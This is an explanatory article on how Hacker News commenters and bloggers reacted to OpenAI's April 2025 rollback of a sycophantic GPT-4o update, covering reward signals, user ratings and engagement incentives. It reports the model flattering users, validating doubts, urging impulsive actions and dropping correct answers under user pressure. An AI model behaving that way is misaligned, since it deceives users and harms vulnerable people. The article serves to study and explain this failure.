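# How Hacker News reacted to the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025

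## The GPT-4o update, its withdrawal and the Hacker News threads

In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company published two explanations within a week. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers and startup founders, argued about both explanations, and in 2026 they were still arguing over the same questions in threads about chatbots and mental health.

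ChatGPT, which opened to the public in November 2022, answers users' messages with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By April 2025 about 500 million people used it each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two explanations (the "first post" from here on). OpenAI released GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, in May 2024 and made it free up to a usage limit. The company kept revising the model under the same name, so users could find its personality changed even though the name had not. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness.

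In AI, sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. A sycophantic model may praise a weak essay, or drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects. On Hacker News, drusepth wondered why everybody had suddenly settled on such a rare word, and comp_throw7 replied that researchers had already been using it.

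GPT-4o first learned to predict text, in a stage called pre-training. A model at this stage can continue a passage but has no consistent way of answering questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the "second post", describes the later steps that give it one. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt. OpenAI rates them and adjusts the model to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely and responses like the lower-rated ones less likely.

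The ratings come from reward signals, which score how well an answer meets OpenAI's different goals: being correct, helpful and safe, pleasing users, and following the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave). When the scores are based on people's judgements of answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The signals can conflict, since a user may like a wrong answer, so the relative weight of each signal affects the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and how much this signal was to blame became one of the main disputes on Hacker News.

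OpenAI can change the model's behaviour much faster by rewording its system prompt than by retraining it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

### From rollout to postmortem

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It made no announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours.

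The Sunday edit to the system prompt was the only part of the repair that outsiders could inspect. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) compared the old and new wordings in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, after someone skilled at extracting hidden prompts had supplied them. The old prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The new one asked for warmth and honesty and told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Some commenters reasonably but wrongly took this for the entire fix, and myfonj thought it hilarious that OpenAI had probably just swapped one phrase for another. OpenAI later confirmed publicly that the "vibe" line had not caused the problem, and the second post describes the edit as a quick mitigation ahead of the full rollback.

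*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a notice on OpenAI's community forum, dates the first post to Tuesday 29 April. In this short post, OpenAI spent a couple of sentences on the diagnosis, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and so produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to let more people test models before release and to offer a choice of default personalities. The post did not explain what had changed in training. The Hacker News user flakiness had hoped for that explanation and complained of finding "no such substance".

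The second post, on Friday 2 May, supplied much of what was missing. In it, OpenAI gave the dates above, described the training and the pre-launch tests, listed the changes in the update, and admitted launching it although some of its own testers felt something was off. OpenAI also described the fault as more serious than in the first post, where it had written that interactions could be unsettling and cause distress. It now wrote that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and it explicitly mentioned mental health.

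Willison's blog entries on the two posts use the posts' titles. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) he called the first post "relatively thin" and found it more notable that OpenAI had published it on its news site at all. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) he was "delighted" with the second post and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails, but for a bug in a model's personality.

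### The forum

Hacker News is owned and funded by Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage startups, though the site's *FAQ* describes the team that runs it as editorially independent. The ownership is slightly relevant here because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was president of Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. According to the FAQ, moderators intervene less when the topic is Y Combinator or one of its startups. Whether or not this policy applied to OpenAI, commenters criticized both the company and Altman.

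Users submit links, vote on them and comment underneath. The basic ranking formula divides a submission's points by a power of the time since it was posted, so new items can overtake older ones with more votes. Comments within a thread are ranked the same way. User flags, moderators and software that demotes overheated discussions also affect rankings. Downvoted comments fade to grey. Haiker's *what is hacker news*, which is an app maker's blog post and not a survey, lists the site's readers as software engineers, startup founders, product people, researchers and investors.

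The main thread is about the first post, "Sycophancy in GPT-4o" (April 2025). A copy on frontpage, a reader site, showed 557 points in February 2026. Points indicate how many people thought the link worth seeing, not which side of any argument they took. Goedecke's blog post, discussed below, and the second post had their own threads.

All of these threads need careful handling as evidence. Commenters chose whether to post, and people annoyed by the flattery had more reason to do so than people who never noticed it. Hacker News hides a comment's score from everyone but its author, and the copy of the main thread does not preserve the ranking, so a remark that hundreds of readers endorsed looks the same as one that nobody liked. Most stories about what ChatGPT did to someone, or to someone's friend, come without a transcript. The threads are much better as a record of which explanations occurred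 to technically minded people in the first days and what objections others raised.

### First reactions

The comment that spread furthest was a joke by whatnow37373 in the main thread, which parodied the withdrawn model's style in response to the announcement of its withdrawal. "Wow - What an excellent update!" it said, then congratulated OpenAI on its courage, its maturity and its talent for "fixing stuff", and offered to draft a future update plan, with code if wanted. Willison told his readers not to miss the top comment on Hacker News, which he called "savage", and he almost certainly meant this one. Hacker News' *Guidelines* discourage snark, and danielvaughn remarked that the site tends to avoid purely humorous comments, but said he had hoped to see something like this at the top. Some readers didn't get the joke at first. Nuzzerino had been about to "roast" the author, and hansmayer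 had thought the comment was by another fan.

WhitneyLand found the style gross even as satire and could not switch it off. WhitneyLand told the model not to give compliments and to check each reply for them, but it kept giving them and then noting its mistake.

The more specific complaints were about praise for bad work. One commenter, onlyrealcuzzo, had written documentation for a back-propagation function (the step in which a neural network learns from its errors) and gave it to four chatbots. Google's Gemini "completely tore it apart" for small inaccuracies and for not suiting any particular audience, and Claude and Grok had similar criticisms. ChatGPT gave it ten out of ten in two categories and 8.5 for accuracy, with emojis, and called it "truly fantastic". The test was informal and used a single document, but unlike most of the anecdotes, it compared models. Another commenter, keyle,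 complained of cheerful phrases like "Solid work!" followed by code that did not run, and of emojis that built up until, by about the fifteenth exchange, there was one on every line. Keyle dealt with this by moving the work to a new conversation. SeanAnderson enjoyed the update at first, but after a while the witty phrasing began to feel placating, and trust in the model "dropped sharply".

A few people had liked the update. MichaelAza had long ago instructed ChatGPT to be dry and a little cynical, and reported that earlier versions only announced that they would be dry before giving a generic answer. The April update really was dry, and even made jokes about Altman. Based on this, glenstein suggested that the flattery might come from the model following cues too closely, which looks bad when the user has given none but rather good when the user has asked for something other than flattery.

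Many commenters were still relieved. "Good riddance", wrote ChrisMarshallNY, who was sick of the "treacly attaboys". The engineer dev0p wanted to be told when an idea was wrong or stupid, so had found GPT-4o unusable and was glad that OpenAI had recognised its mistake. Another of dev0p's worries was how a machine that always agrees might affect people in a fragile state of mind, and other commenters supported this concern with reports of delusions. But intellectronica thought OpenAI had made a worse mistake by giving in to the crowd on Twitter when it could have taught users to expect their chatbot to change over time.

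Some commenters suspected that OpenAI had staged the affair. "Looks like a complete stunt to prop up attention", wrote rvz, and ivape had the same gut reaction. Most replies were impatient. TZubiri asked why a company would damage its own reputation and risk liability for publicity, and mrcwinn pointed out that ChatGPT was already growing explosively and didn't need it. The objectors have the stronger argument, because OpenAI had not announced the update, which would make little sense for a publicity campaign, and it later listed that silence among its errors. A subtler suspicion remained, that the flattery itself had served to keep people using the product.

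#### The business plan

One example that came up repeatedly was from a Reddit user who had submitted a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and reported that ChatGPT called it genius and advised putting $30,000 into it. In the excerpts Willison reproduced, the reply calls the plan "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and compliments the user on having thought through production, safety and marketing.

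In the main thread, clysm called the exchange "absolute bull" and said somebody had faked it, because the prompt and response were in exactly the same style. Another commenter, spoaceman7777, also thought it was a hoax. But simonw thought the matching style made the exchange more believable, because the system prompt had told GPT-4o to match the user's tone, and called this instruction "the root of this whole issue". Similarly, kromem thought the reply was full of GPT-4o's habits and resembled many other samples from the same days.

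OpenAI has since said that the "vibe" line did not cause the sycophancy, which refutes simonw's claim about the root of the issue. But the line was in the prompt, and a model instructed to copy the user's manner will produce replies that sound like the user, so the resemblance is poor evidence of forgery. It doesn't prove the exchange authentic either, and nobody in the thread settled the matter. jsbg raised a different objection that may matter more, which is that the full response contained a market analysis that "basically says this isn't the best idea". If so, the exchange could be genuine and still less damning than its headline. However, getnormality looked at what seemed to be one of the better runs and found that even that response treated demand for the product as given and included no question about who would enjoy receiving it.

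#### Whose taste?

Almost all of these critics used ChatGPT for work with right and wrong answers, and thinkingemote doubted that they were OpenAI's intended audience. The companies behind the big chatbots want mass adoption, thinkingemote argued, "they want your grandmother to use their services", and making the chatbots overly nice is part of the plan. That niceness had annoyed early adopters, who can easily switch to a rival, so for now a company has to please both groups.

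Sean Goedecke had made a similar point the day before OpenAI's first post, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*. A dark pattern is a design that leads users to do things they would prefer not to do. Developers on Twitter hated the update, but they are a minority of ChatGPT's users, and he thought it at least plausible that the average user loves being validated by ChatGPT for the same reasons people enjoy validation from one another. Only OpenAI had the figures to check this, and the little it has disclosed fits his guess, since the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it.

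Reactions to the model's encouragement may depend on the task as much as on the kind of person. Another commenter in the main thread, empath75, welcomed it when inventing ideas for a Dungeons & Dragons campaign, where the quality of the ideas did not matter, but found the same model "extremely annoying" when preparing for a job interview.

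## Did training on user ratings cause the flattery?

Critics who blamed user ratings drew on a sentence in OpenAI's first post, where the company wrote that it trains its models partly by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". In frontpage's copy of the main thread, karmakaze quoted the sentence and asked how anyone could have known that likes lead to problems, then answered, "Oh yeah, Facebook." Another commenter, andyferris, argued that Facebook had stirred up short-term emotion and ruined its platform by tuning it to whatever users reacted to, and that OpenAI risked doing the same to a language model. In andyferris's view, a model is useful because it has knowledge that its typical user lacks, and training it on that user's approval makes it an echo chamber.

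The commenter kmacdough quoted Goodhart's law as the general principle: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People often click thumbs-up when an answer has helped them, so thumbs-ups are a decent measure of quality as long as nobody is trying to collect them. Reinforcement learning makes them a target, so any kind of answer that earns them becomes more common, whether it earns them by being right or by flattering the user, and praise is much easier to produce than a correct answer. kmacdough wrote that there are "a thousand ways" to get more thumbs-ups and that only a few of them benefit users.

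Daemonologist thought the problem was broader than one batch of ratings. In that commenter's experience, language models had always leaned towards sycophancy, which seemed to be "a fundamental weakness of training on human preference". When gwd replied that the very early ones had not, hexaga asked whether those models had gone through RLHF at all, and recalled that they had only learned to imitate example answers. If so, the flattery began with preference training. Hexaga suspected that this was unavoidable, because a model that learns to produce what people prefer will sometimes learn to flatter them. This evidence comes from a few people's memories of old chatbots, and tbrake offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a counterexample, because briefly in 2023 it insisted it was right when it was wrong.

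John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a narrower and more useful suggestion, which Nathan Lambert (2025) quoted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. Schulman said that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, and he called the question important and understudied. People have a stake in praise for their own essay that a stranger comparing two reviews of it does not, and a thumbs button always collects the verdict of the person who asked. On this view, ChatGPT's user ratings are riskier than hired raters' judgements, and "human preference" is too broad an explanation. Hired raters would not fully solve the problem, since they can share a user's mistaken belief or miss an error.

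In the main thread, roywiggins offered a rival explanation that doesn't involve ratings. He or she argued that companies make models more agreeable because that is much easier than making them more correct. If a stubborn model berates a user who is right, the company looks bad, but if an agreeable model gives way to a user who is wrong, the mistake looks like the user's. This could well explain a persistent tendency to agree, but not why the behaviour became so much worse in the last week of April. OpenAI doesn't describe such a decision in either post.

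### OpenAI's account

In the second post, OpenAI partly agreed with the critics of ratings, but attributed the flattery to several changes acting together. The April update combined better use of user feedback, memory (information about a user that ChatGPT carries over between conversations), fresher data and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added the thumbs-based reward signal. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not describe this primary signal further. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the flattery further. Memory also made it worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

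An invented example shows how a change in the weighting can do this. Suppose the model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, and the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the combined scores are:

- Candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
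- Flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer wins when 0.7*w* is greater than 0.2, which means when *w* is above 2/7, or about 0.29. With a weight of 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. Raising the weight to 0.4 makes the flattering answer win by 0.72 to 0.64, even though neither answer has changed and the candid one still scores higher on the primary signal.

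A second change can move the threshold. Suppose memory lets the model tailor its praise to the user, which raises the flattering answer's rating from 0.9 to 1. The flattering answer now scores higher overall at any weight above 0.25, so a weight of 0.27 is safe without memory and unsafe with it. Two changes could therefore each pass their own tests and fail together. Real training is messier because it gradually shifts the probabilities of a great many possible answers, and OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

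Lambert explained how the new signal might have worked. A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. Thumbs data consists of single answers rated up or down, so OpenAI seems to have trained a different kind of reward model that predicts which way the user will click. He thought this model was probably too easy to over-optimize, since reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to increase whichever is simplest. He understood that people click thumbs-down in frustration, but he had long wondered who clicks thumbs-up, and he was not surprised to see it associated with answers that bait users into engaging. A blunter commentary, *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, predicts that feedback of this kind will produce sycophancy "up to an absurd level".

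All of this is plausible, but OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have" played a part. OpenAI could test the diagnosis by training the same model again without the ratings signal and checking whether the flattery goes away. It did not report such a test in the second post, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the effect came from ratings.

#### Were ratings new?

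In a note added to his essay, Goedecke said he considered the second post's most interesting disclosure to be that OpenAI had not previously used ChatGPT's thumbs data in reinforcement learning at all. He may be right, but he stated this more firmly than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on the thumbs data, so that particular signal was new. But it also wrote that it had wanted to "better incorporate" user feedback, which suggests that it was already incorporating some. The sentence that karmakaze quoted from the first post is also in the present tense and seems to describe normal practice. The posts are consistent if OpenAI had previously used ratings in another way, such as to choose answers for the model to imitate, or if the first post was describing its practice as of the April update.

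If he is right, ratings cannot explain the flattery that came before. Goedecke wrote that people had been making fun of it for months, and in the main thread joshstrange complained that ChatGPT's voice mode had been saying "Great question!" since long before the update. Goedecke's original essay had attributed the habit partly to rewards for thumbs-up clicks. He also suggested other causes, including competition on "arena" benchmarks, where people compare anonymous answers and pick the one they like more.

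Another explanation came from a tweet by Mikhail Parakhin, whom Goedecke described as an AI insider. Parakhin said the first plan for memory was to let users see and edit the profile the model had built of them. But people were "ridiculously sensitive" to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the profiles had to be hidden, and the extreme sycophancy training followed. In his account, memory was a reason to train the model to flatter, whereas OpenAI said only that it sometimes made the flattery worse.

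### The thread on the second post

The second post gave more detail, and several commenters in its Hacker News thread discussed what a click or a vote can record. One pointed out that in ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons, users choose the better of two answers without saying why, although the answers may differ in accuracy, clarity and tone at once. Another had this problem when they kept voting for answers with equations and tables over blocks of descriptive text. The more sycophantic answer was always the one with the equations, so their votes rewarded flattery unintentionally. A third commenter disliked the technology so much that they gave every answer a thumbs-down, which adds noise to the data but no preference for flattery.

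One commenter also reasoned that because GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's best model, employees were presumably using the newer o3 and leaving GPT-4o to updates driven by its loudest users. In the main thread, practice9 had likewise guessed that this was why nobody at the company had noticed the flattery. Lambert considered a version of this a reasonable criticism, since many people at leading labs use carefully written prompts or special model versions and so don't see what the average user sees. But the theory can't fully explain what happened, because some of OpenAI's own testers had felt that something was off.

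In the second post's thread, a programmer blamed memory for the flattery, comparing it to global state in a program, where something stored earlier can unexpectedly change a later result. The analogy is reasonable and fits OpenAI's remark that memory mattered in some cases. However, the programmer had developed the theory while talking with GPT-4o, and others objected that a model has no information about its own internals and will make up an explanation if asked for one.

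A more pessimistic commenter thought no change to the training would last, because people want flattery and will choose the models that make them feel good. In this view, the April update was merely clumsy, and later ones would adjust the praise to a level each user wouldn't notice.

### Was it only the system prompt?

Several people in the main thread looked for the cause in the system prompt instead. Simonw blamed the line about matching the user's vibe, myfonj thought rewording the prompt was most of the fix, and minimaxir noted that one of OpenAI's fixes was "simply" to add a phrase against sycophantic flattery. As of 30 April, OpenAI had not confirmed that removing the "vibe" line was part of the fix, but Willison (2025) wrote that he had decided to believe it "in the absence of a denial".

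But there is good evidence that the prompt was not the only cause. Lambert stressed that the April update was a new set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and OpenAI still put the old model back after editing the prompt. WhitneyLand's failed attempt to forbid compliments also suggests that the habit was in the weights. whimsicalism was surprised by how little o3 flattered, and practice9 believed that o3 and GPT-4o had the same system prompt. If they did, the prompt alone can't have caused the flattery.

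OpenAI wrote that it edited the prompt on Sunday to reduce "much of the negative impact" quickly, so the prompt still had some influence. But an instruction that suppresses flattery can work whatever caused the flattery. TZubiri warned at the time against fixing only the visible part of a problem.

### The dissenters

MichaelAza, who had enjoyed the update's dry jokes, disputed both the criticism of it and the explanation for its flattery. This commenter thought the new version was "much much better" at following personality instructions, and that people who had given it none got the default, which was "a bit of a sycophant". If so, the flattery was a side effect of an improvement. But WhitneyLand's explicit instruction did not work, and thrbdndndn found the same version "quite poor" at following simple formatting instructions. Perhaps the update was better at adopting a tone but worse at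 obeying a prohibition. Kace91 similarly advised WhitneyLand to avoid negative instructions, because they can bring out the behaviour they forbid.

In January 2026 a Hacker News thread titled "AI sycophancy panic" drew 57 points and 103 comments, including an argument over whether models have opinions at all. RainyDayTmrw had raised a related doubt in the main thread, writing that people were applying human value judgements to something that can't hold values. If models have no opinions, their flattery doesn't hide a real view the way a human sycophant's does.

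A model is sycophantic if its answer moves towards the user's view when the facts haven't changed, whether or not it has a hidden opinion. The commenter blobbers described a clear case from some financial analysis. ChatGPT changed a plus sign to a minus when corrected, then changed it back when blobbers pretended to be unsure, even though the minus was right throughout.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, measured sycophancy by Claude's outward behaviour in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison (2026) quoted in May. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

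The figures are one company's measurements of its own model, and they depend on the classifier's judgement. They don't establish whether ratings caused the behaviour, but they do show that sycophancy continued after OpenAI withdrew the update and also occurs outside ChatGPT. Another Hacker News commenter had noticed less flattery in answers to factual prompts, and thought that less factual ones left more room for it. The figures for spirituality and relationships fit this explanation well, since it is much harder to show that an answer is wrong on those topics than in a financial formula.

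### Proposed remedies

Andyferris wanted OpenAI to stop training on ratings directly. People could instead study the ratings for trends, then direct research at the weak spots. This would remove the signal that OpenAI added in April, but if daemonologist is right about preference training in general, some flattery would remain. The training would also lose useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI did not promise to make this change. In its second post, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, which could catch a flattering model whatever the cause.

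In its first post, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would reduce flattery only if users tire of it. In the main thread, mvkel compared flattery to the Pepsi Challenge, in which tasters preferred the sweeter drink after a sip but a less sweet one over a whole can. If people tire of praise in the same way, ratings collected over weeks would count against it. Tyre objected that a model shouldn't affirm everything people say "even if users feel good about that long-term". Measuring long-term satisfaction can't detect harm to users who stay satisfied.

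Other proposals would give users more control:

- **Fixed model versions.** Keyle wanted to keep paying for the original GPT-4o, and cadamsdotcom argued that a tool should behave the same way every time, like a hammer. When aembleton replied that language models are not deterministic, sega_sai drew the right distinction: random variation between answers is one thing, and a change from day to day in the whole range of likely answers is another. Fixed versions would prevent such changes, though a user who had fixed a flattering version would keep the flattery.
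- **Published system prompts.** Qwertox wanted prompts to be public and legally binding. Readers would then not have to rely on extracted copies, whose accuracy vunderba questioned. But a published prompt would not have revealed the new reward signal. Lambert preferred a public statement of intended behaviour, like OpenAI's Model Spec, because it gives outsiders something to judge the model against. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April, so publishing one is clearly not sufficient.
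- **Selectable personalities.** Surume wanted users to decide how much flattery they get, and jmilloy suggested options such as sceptic, supportive friend and professional colleague. This would settle differences of taste. It might not help with accuracy, since gwd considered "Great question!" annoying but harmless and was much more worried about a model that backs down when a user questions a true statement. Taurath had already tried an "encouraging" setting and found that even a request for cold analysis got "YES, of COURSE!"

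Users could also try presenting their work as someone else's, which needs nothing from OpenAI. Goedecke had advised this, and petesergeant did it when they wanted feedback on some writing, telling the model that they had paid someone else to write it and needed help evaluating the result. This removes the cue that praise will please the user, and it is probably the most practical of these suggestions for an essay or a piece of code. It is harder to do in a conversation about one's own life, and it can suggest to the model that the user hopes to find faults. In a later post Goedecke warned that sycophancy can "manifest as disagreement", so a harsh review may also be sycophantic.

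## Was the flattery meant to keep people using ChatGPT?

Many commenters thought OpenAI wanted the flattery because people talk longer to a chatbot that praises them. They often merged three claims: that OpenAI set out to make GPT-4o flatter people, that it accepted the flattery because its usage figures looked good, and that it had an incentive to do so. The evidence for the incentive is strong, and there is fairly good evidence that OpenAI let favourable figures outweigh its testers' doubts. The evidence that it set out to make GPT-4o flatter people is much weaker and comes mostly from one tweet.

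### The case for intent

In frontpage's copy of the main thread, much of this argument appeared under whatnow37373's parody, which ended by offering more help. dpfu saw the style as a strategy to keep users talking for longer, "linguistic design as an engagement device". When ChatGPT started prompting globalnode, globalnode at first kept the conversation going out of politeness, but later ignored the prompts. sumitkumar asked for a simple test app and mostly went along with whatever ChatGPT suggested next. ChatGPT estimated the market at $2–20 billion, wrote a one-page investor pitch and a slide deck, and then offered a Keynote file of the deck. This seemed more dangerous to sumitkumar than Instagram, which had only led to going to the gym, visiting some tourist spots and buying "some plastic".

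"Glazing is the infinite scroll of AI", wrote gukov, using slang for excessive praise. An infinite scroll keeps loading new posts, so the reader never reaches a natural place to stop. The comparison fits ChatGPT's closing offers better than its praise, because an offer removes the stopping point, while praise only makes the conversation more pleasant. Another commenter, Bloating, suggested a variable-ratio reward schedule, in which rewards come unpredictably, as they do from a slot machine. That fits less well, because ChatGPT praised nearly everything after the April update.

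One commenter, caseyy, thought the flattery was "probably pretty intentional". Caseyy argued that many people use ChatGPT as a friend, therapist or enabler and would stop paying if it didn't flatter them. Caseyy compared this to romance scams, in which the scammer showers a victim with affection before taking their money, and predicted that AI companies would turn to emotional manipulation once they ran out of other ways to grow, as companies already do when they tell departing subscribers "We will be heartbroken". As a demonstration, caseyy invited paying users to try Monday, a version of ChatGPT that mocks them, and see whether they wanted to unsubscribe. Wanting to unsubscribe wouldn't show that they had been paying for flattery, because they might just dislike being insulted.

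Other commenters proposed motives that had less to do with current subscribers. cvwright thought OpenAI probably needed usage figures to show investors. piva00 thought the company wanted training data, because every conversation and thumbs-up gives it material that its competitors can't get, which might be its best chance of a lasting advantage. nialv7 argued that OpenAI had a reason to keep people engaged with GPT-4o and "lure" them into paying, because GPT-4o was free up to a cap while o3 was only for paying users.

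### Long chats and who pays for them

imgabe asked why OpenAI would want longer conversations at all. "It's not like they're showing ads", imgabe wrote, and users paid either nothing or a fixed monthly fee, so longer chats only raised OpenAI's costs. On this view, ChatGPT's business resembled a gym's, which makes the most money from members who pay and never turn up.

This is a good objection to the idea that OpenAI earned money directly from long chats. It is weaker against the other motives, because a company can lose money on a conversation and still gain a subscriber, training data or a better figure to show investors. OpenAI might also care less about how long people chat than about whether they come back the next day, because a subscriber who never opens ChatGPT may well cancel.

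jll29 answered the point about advertising with "Not yet", citing unverified reports of a "buy this" button in ChatGPT's code and an OpenAI help page about shopping. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. imgabe's premise was therefore correct in April 2025 but no longer holds for those users. Each extra message still costs computing power, but it can now also be an opportunity to show an advertisement. This doesn't show that OpenAI had advertising in mind when it trained the April update. It does make the incentive stronger now than it was when the commenters were arguing about it.

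derektank was optimistic for a related reason. Facebook's interests had diverged from its users' because they were not its customers, whereas OpenAI's users pay it directly, which should make it build what is good for them. krackers replied that OpenAI would still want each user to form a long-term bond with the product, since that makes it harder to switch to a competitor. derektank's argument is also weakest for GPT-4o, which was the model that people got without paying.

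Commenters also disagreed about OpenAI's promise to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". esafak welcomed it, saying that the software industry neglects long-term value because it is harder to estimate. im3w1l thought it sounded like reinforcement learning on user retention, "which could have some undesired effects". OpenAI did not explain how it would measure satisfaction, so either reading is possible. Counting how many people still use ChatGPT after a month would justify im3w1l's worry, while asking them at that point whether the advice was any good would give esafak more reason to be pleased.

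SeanAnderson, who had briefly enjoyed the model before their trust in it collapsed, thought OpenAI was trying to maximize engagement but wouldn't want people to use the product heavily once and "then be grossed out a few sessions later". krackers similarly thought OpenAI had aimed at retention and overshot, since nobody would have wanted the flattery to be so obvious. If they are right, the April update failed even as an attempt to make people use ChatGPT more.

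### The "dark pattern" argument

Goedecke thought the backlash was a reaction to clumsy flattery and didn't show that users dislike flattery in general. In his view, the April update overdid the flattery and made it obvious, at least to engineers who knew AI well. A model that flattered more subtly would draw fewer complaints, and the incentive to build one would remain after the rollback.

Goedecke's examples of ordinary dark patterns were subscriptions that are easy to start but take a phone call to cancel, and prices that creep up during a purchase. He counted constant praise as another when it leads people to spend more time talking to a model. He also described a cycle that could follow, in which someone whom ChatGPT has convinced of their genius publishes a "groundbreaking" blog post, readers ignore or criticize it, and the disappointed author goes back to ChatGPT for comfort. He compared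 this to sending new religious converts to knock on strangers' doors, where rude receptions drive them back to the church. This part of the essay is conjecture, and he offered no evidence that a model had been trained to create such a cycle.

Goedecke called sycophancy the first dark pattern in language models. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of 660 test prompts published in March, had already classified it as one of six kinds of dark pattern. "User retention" was a separate category, so a model's flattery could count as manipulative whether or not it brought users back.

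According to Goedecke, some Hacker News commenters objected that sycophancy isn't a dark pattern because it emerges from training and AI companies don't intend it. He replied that dark patterns can be accidental, since a customer who can't unsubscribe doesn't care whether the company broke the button on purpose. He also argued that sycophancy is largely deliberate anyway, and is meant to raise benchmark scores and retain users.

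The first answer is right about the harm, but it doesn't quite fit his own definition of dark patterns as interfaces "designed to trick users". A broken button is better described as a fault, at least until the company knows about it and decides not to repair it. Similarly, the difference between intending flattery and accepting it matters because a company that discovers its model is flattering people and leaves it that way has made a choice, even if the flattery began by accident.

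For the second answer, his best evidence was the tweet in which Parakhin traced the sycophancy training to users' anger at their memory profiles. If the account is accurate, somebody did decide to train a model to be more flattering. But Parakhin said the motive was to avoid offending people, and he didn't mention keeping them in conversation. The passage Goedecke quoted also doesn't date that training or tie it to the April update. Goedecke asked o3 for honest criticism of his personality. It had access to memory but, as he understood it, hadn't been given the sycophancy training. He "wasn't hugely impressed", because its criticisms were mostly about how he used AI, such as being demanding about rephrasing.

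Esben Kran, who led the work on *DarkBench*, made a more careful claim in VentureBeat's *Darkness rising*. Kran said companies chasing profit and engagement may have an incentive to "introduce or tolerate" sycophancy. This wording covers both deliberate design and negligence, with the same incentive behind each.

Commenters in another Hacker News thread had the same dispute in December 2025, with little new evidence on either side. One wrote that AI companies had found through testing that praise makes people use a chatbot more, and were trying to build the most addictive product they could. Another asked for evidence, and thought the praise was a by-product of RLHF. Like imgabe, this commenter pointed out that there were no advertisements yet and that running the model costs money. A reply compared AI companies to earlier startups that spent investors' money on acquiring customers and hoped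 to make a profit later.

### The decision to launch

The best evidence about OpenAI's reasoning comes from its second post. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how different users respond to two versions of a product. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns". For the April update, these tests seemed to show that users liked the model, and most of the automated evaluations also looked good, but some expert testers had doubts.

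OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". No one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no pre-launch test for it.

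In November 2025 the New York Times published a fuller account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary with long extracts, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model. The company, in Slashdot's word, "overruled" them when A/B testing showed that users kept coming back. The Times itself described the model as "too eager to keep the conversation going" and too ready to validate the user.

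The two accounts are compatible, but the second is more damaging because "users kept coming back" is a measure of engagement, while "users liked it" could mean that they rated the answers highly. Together they are fairly good evidence that OpenAI accepted a model its own specialists had doubts about because people used it more. They don't show that anyone recognised the flattery and chose to keep it, and the fact that OpenAI withdrew the update within days of launch also counts against that.

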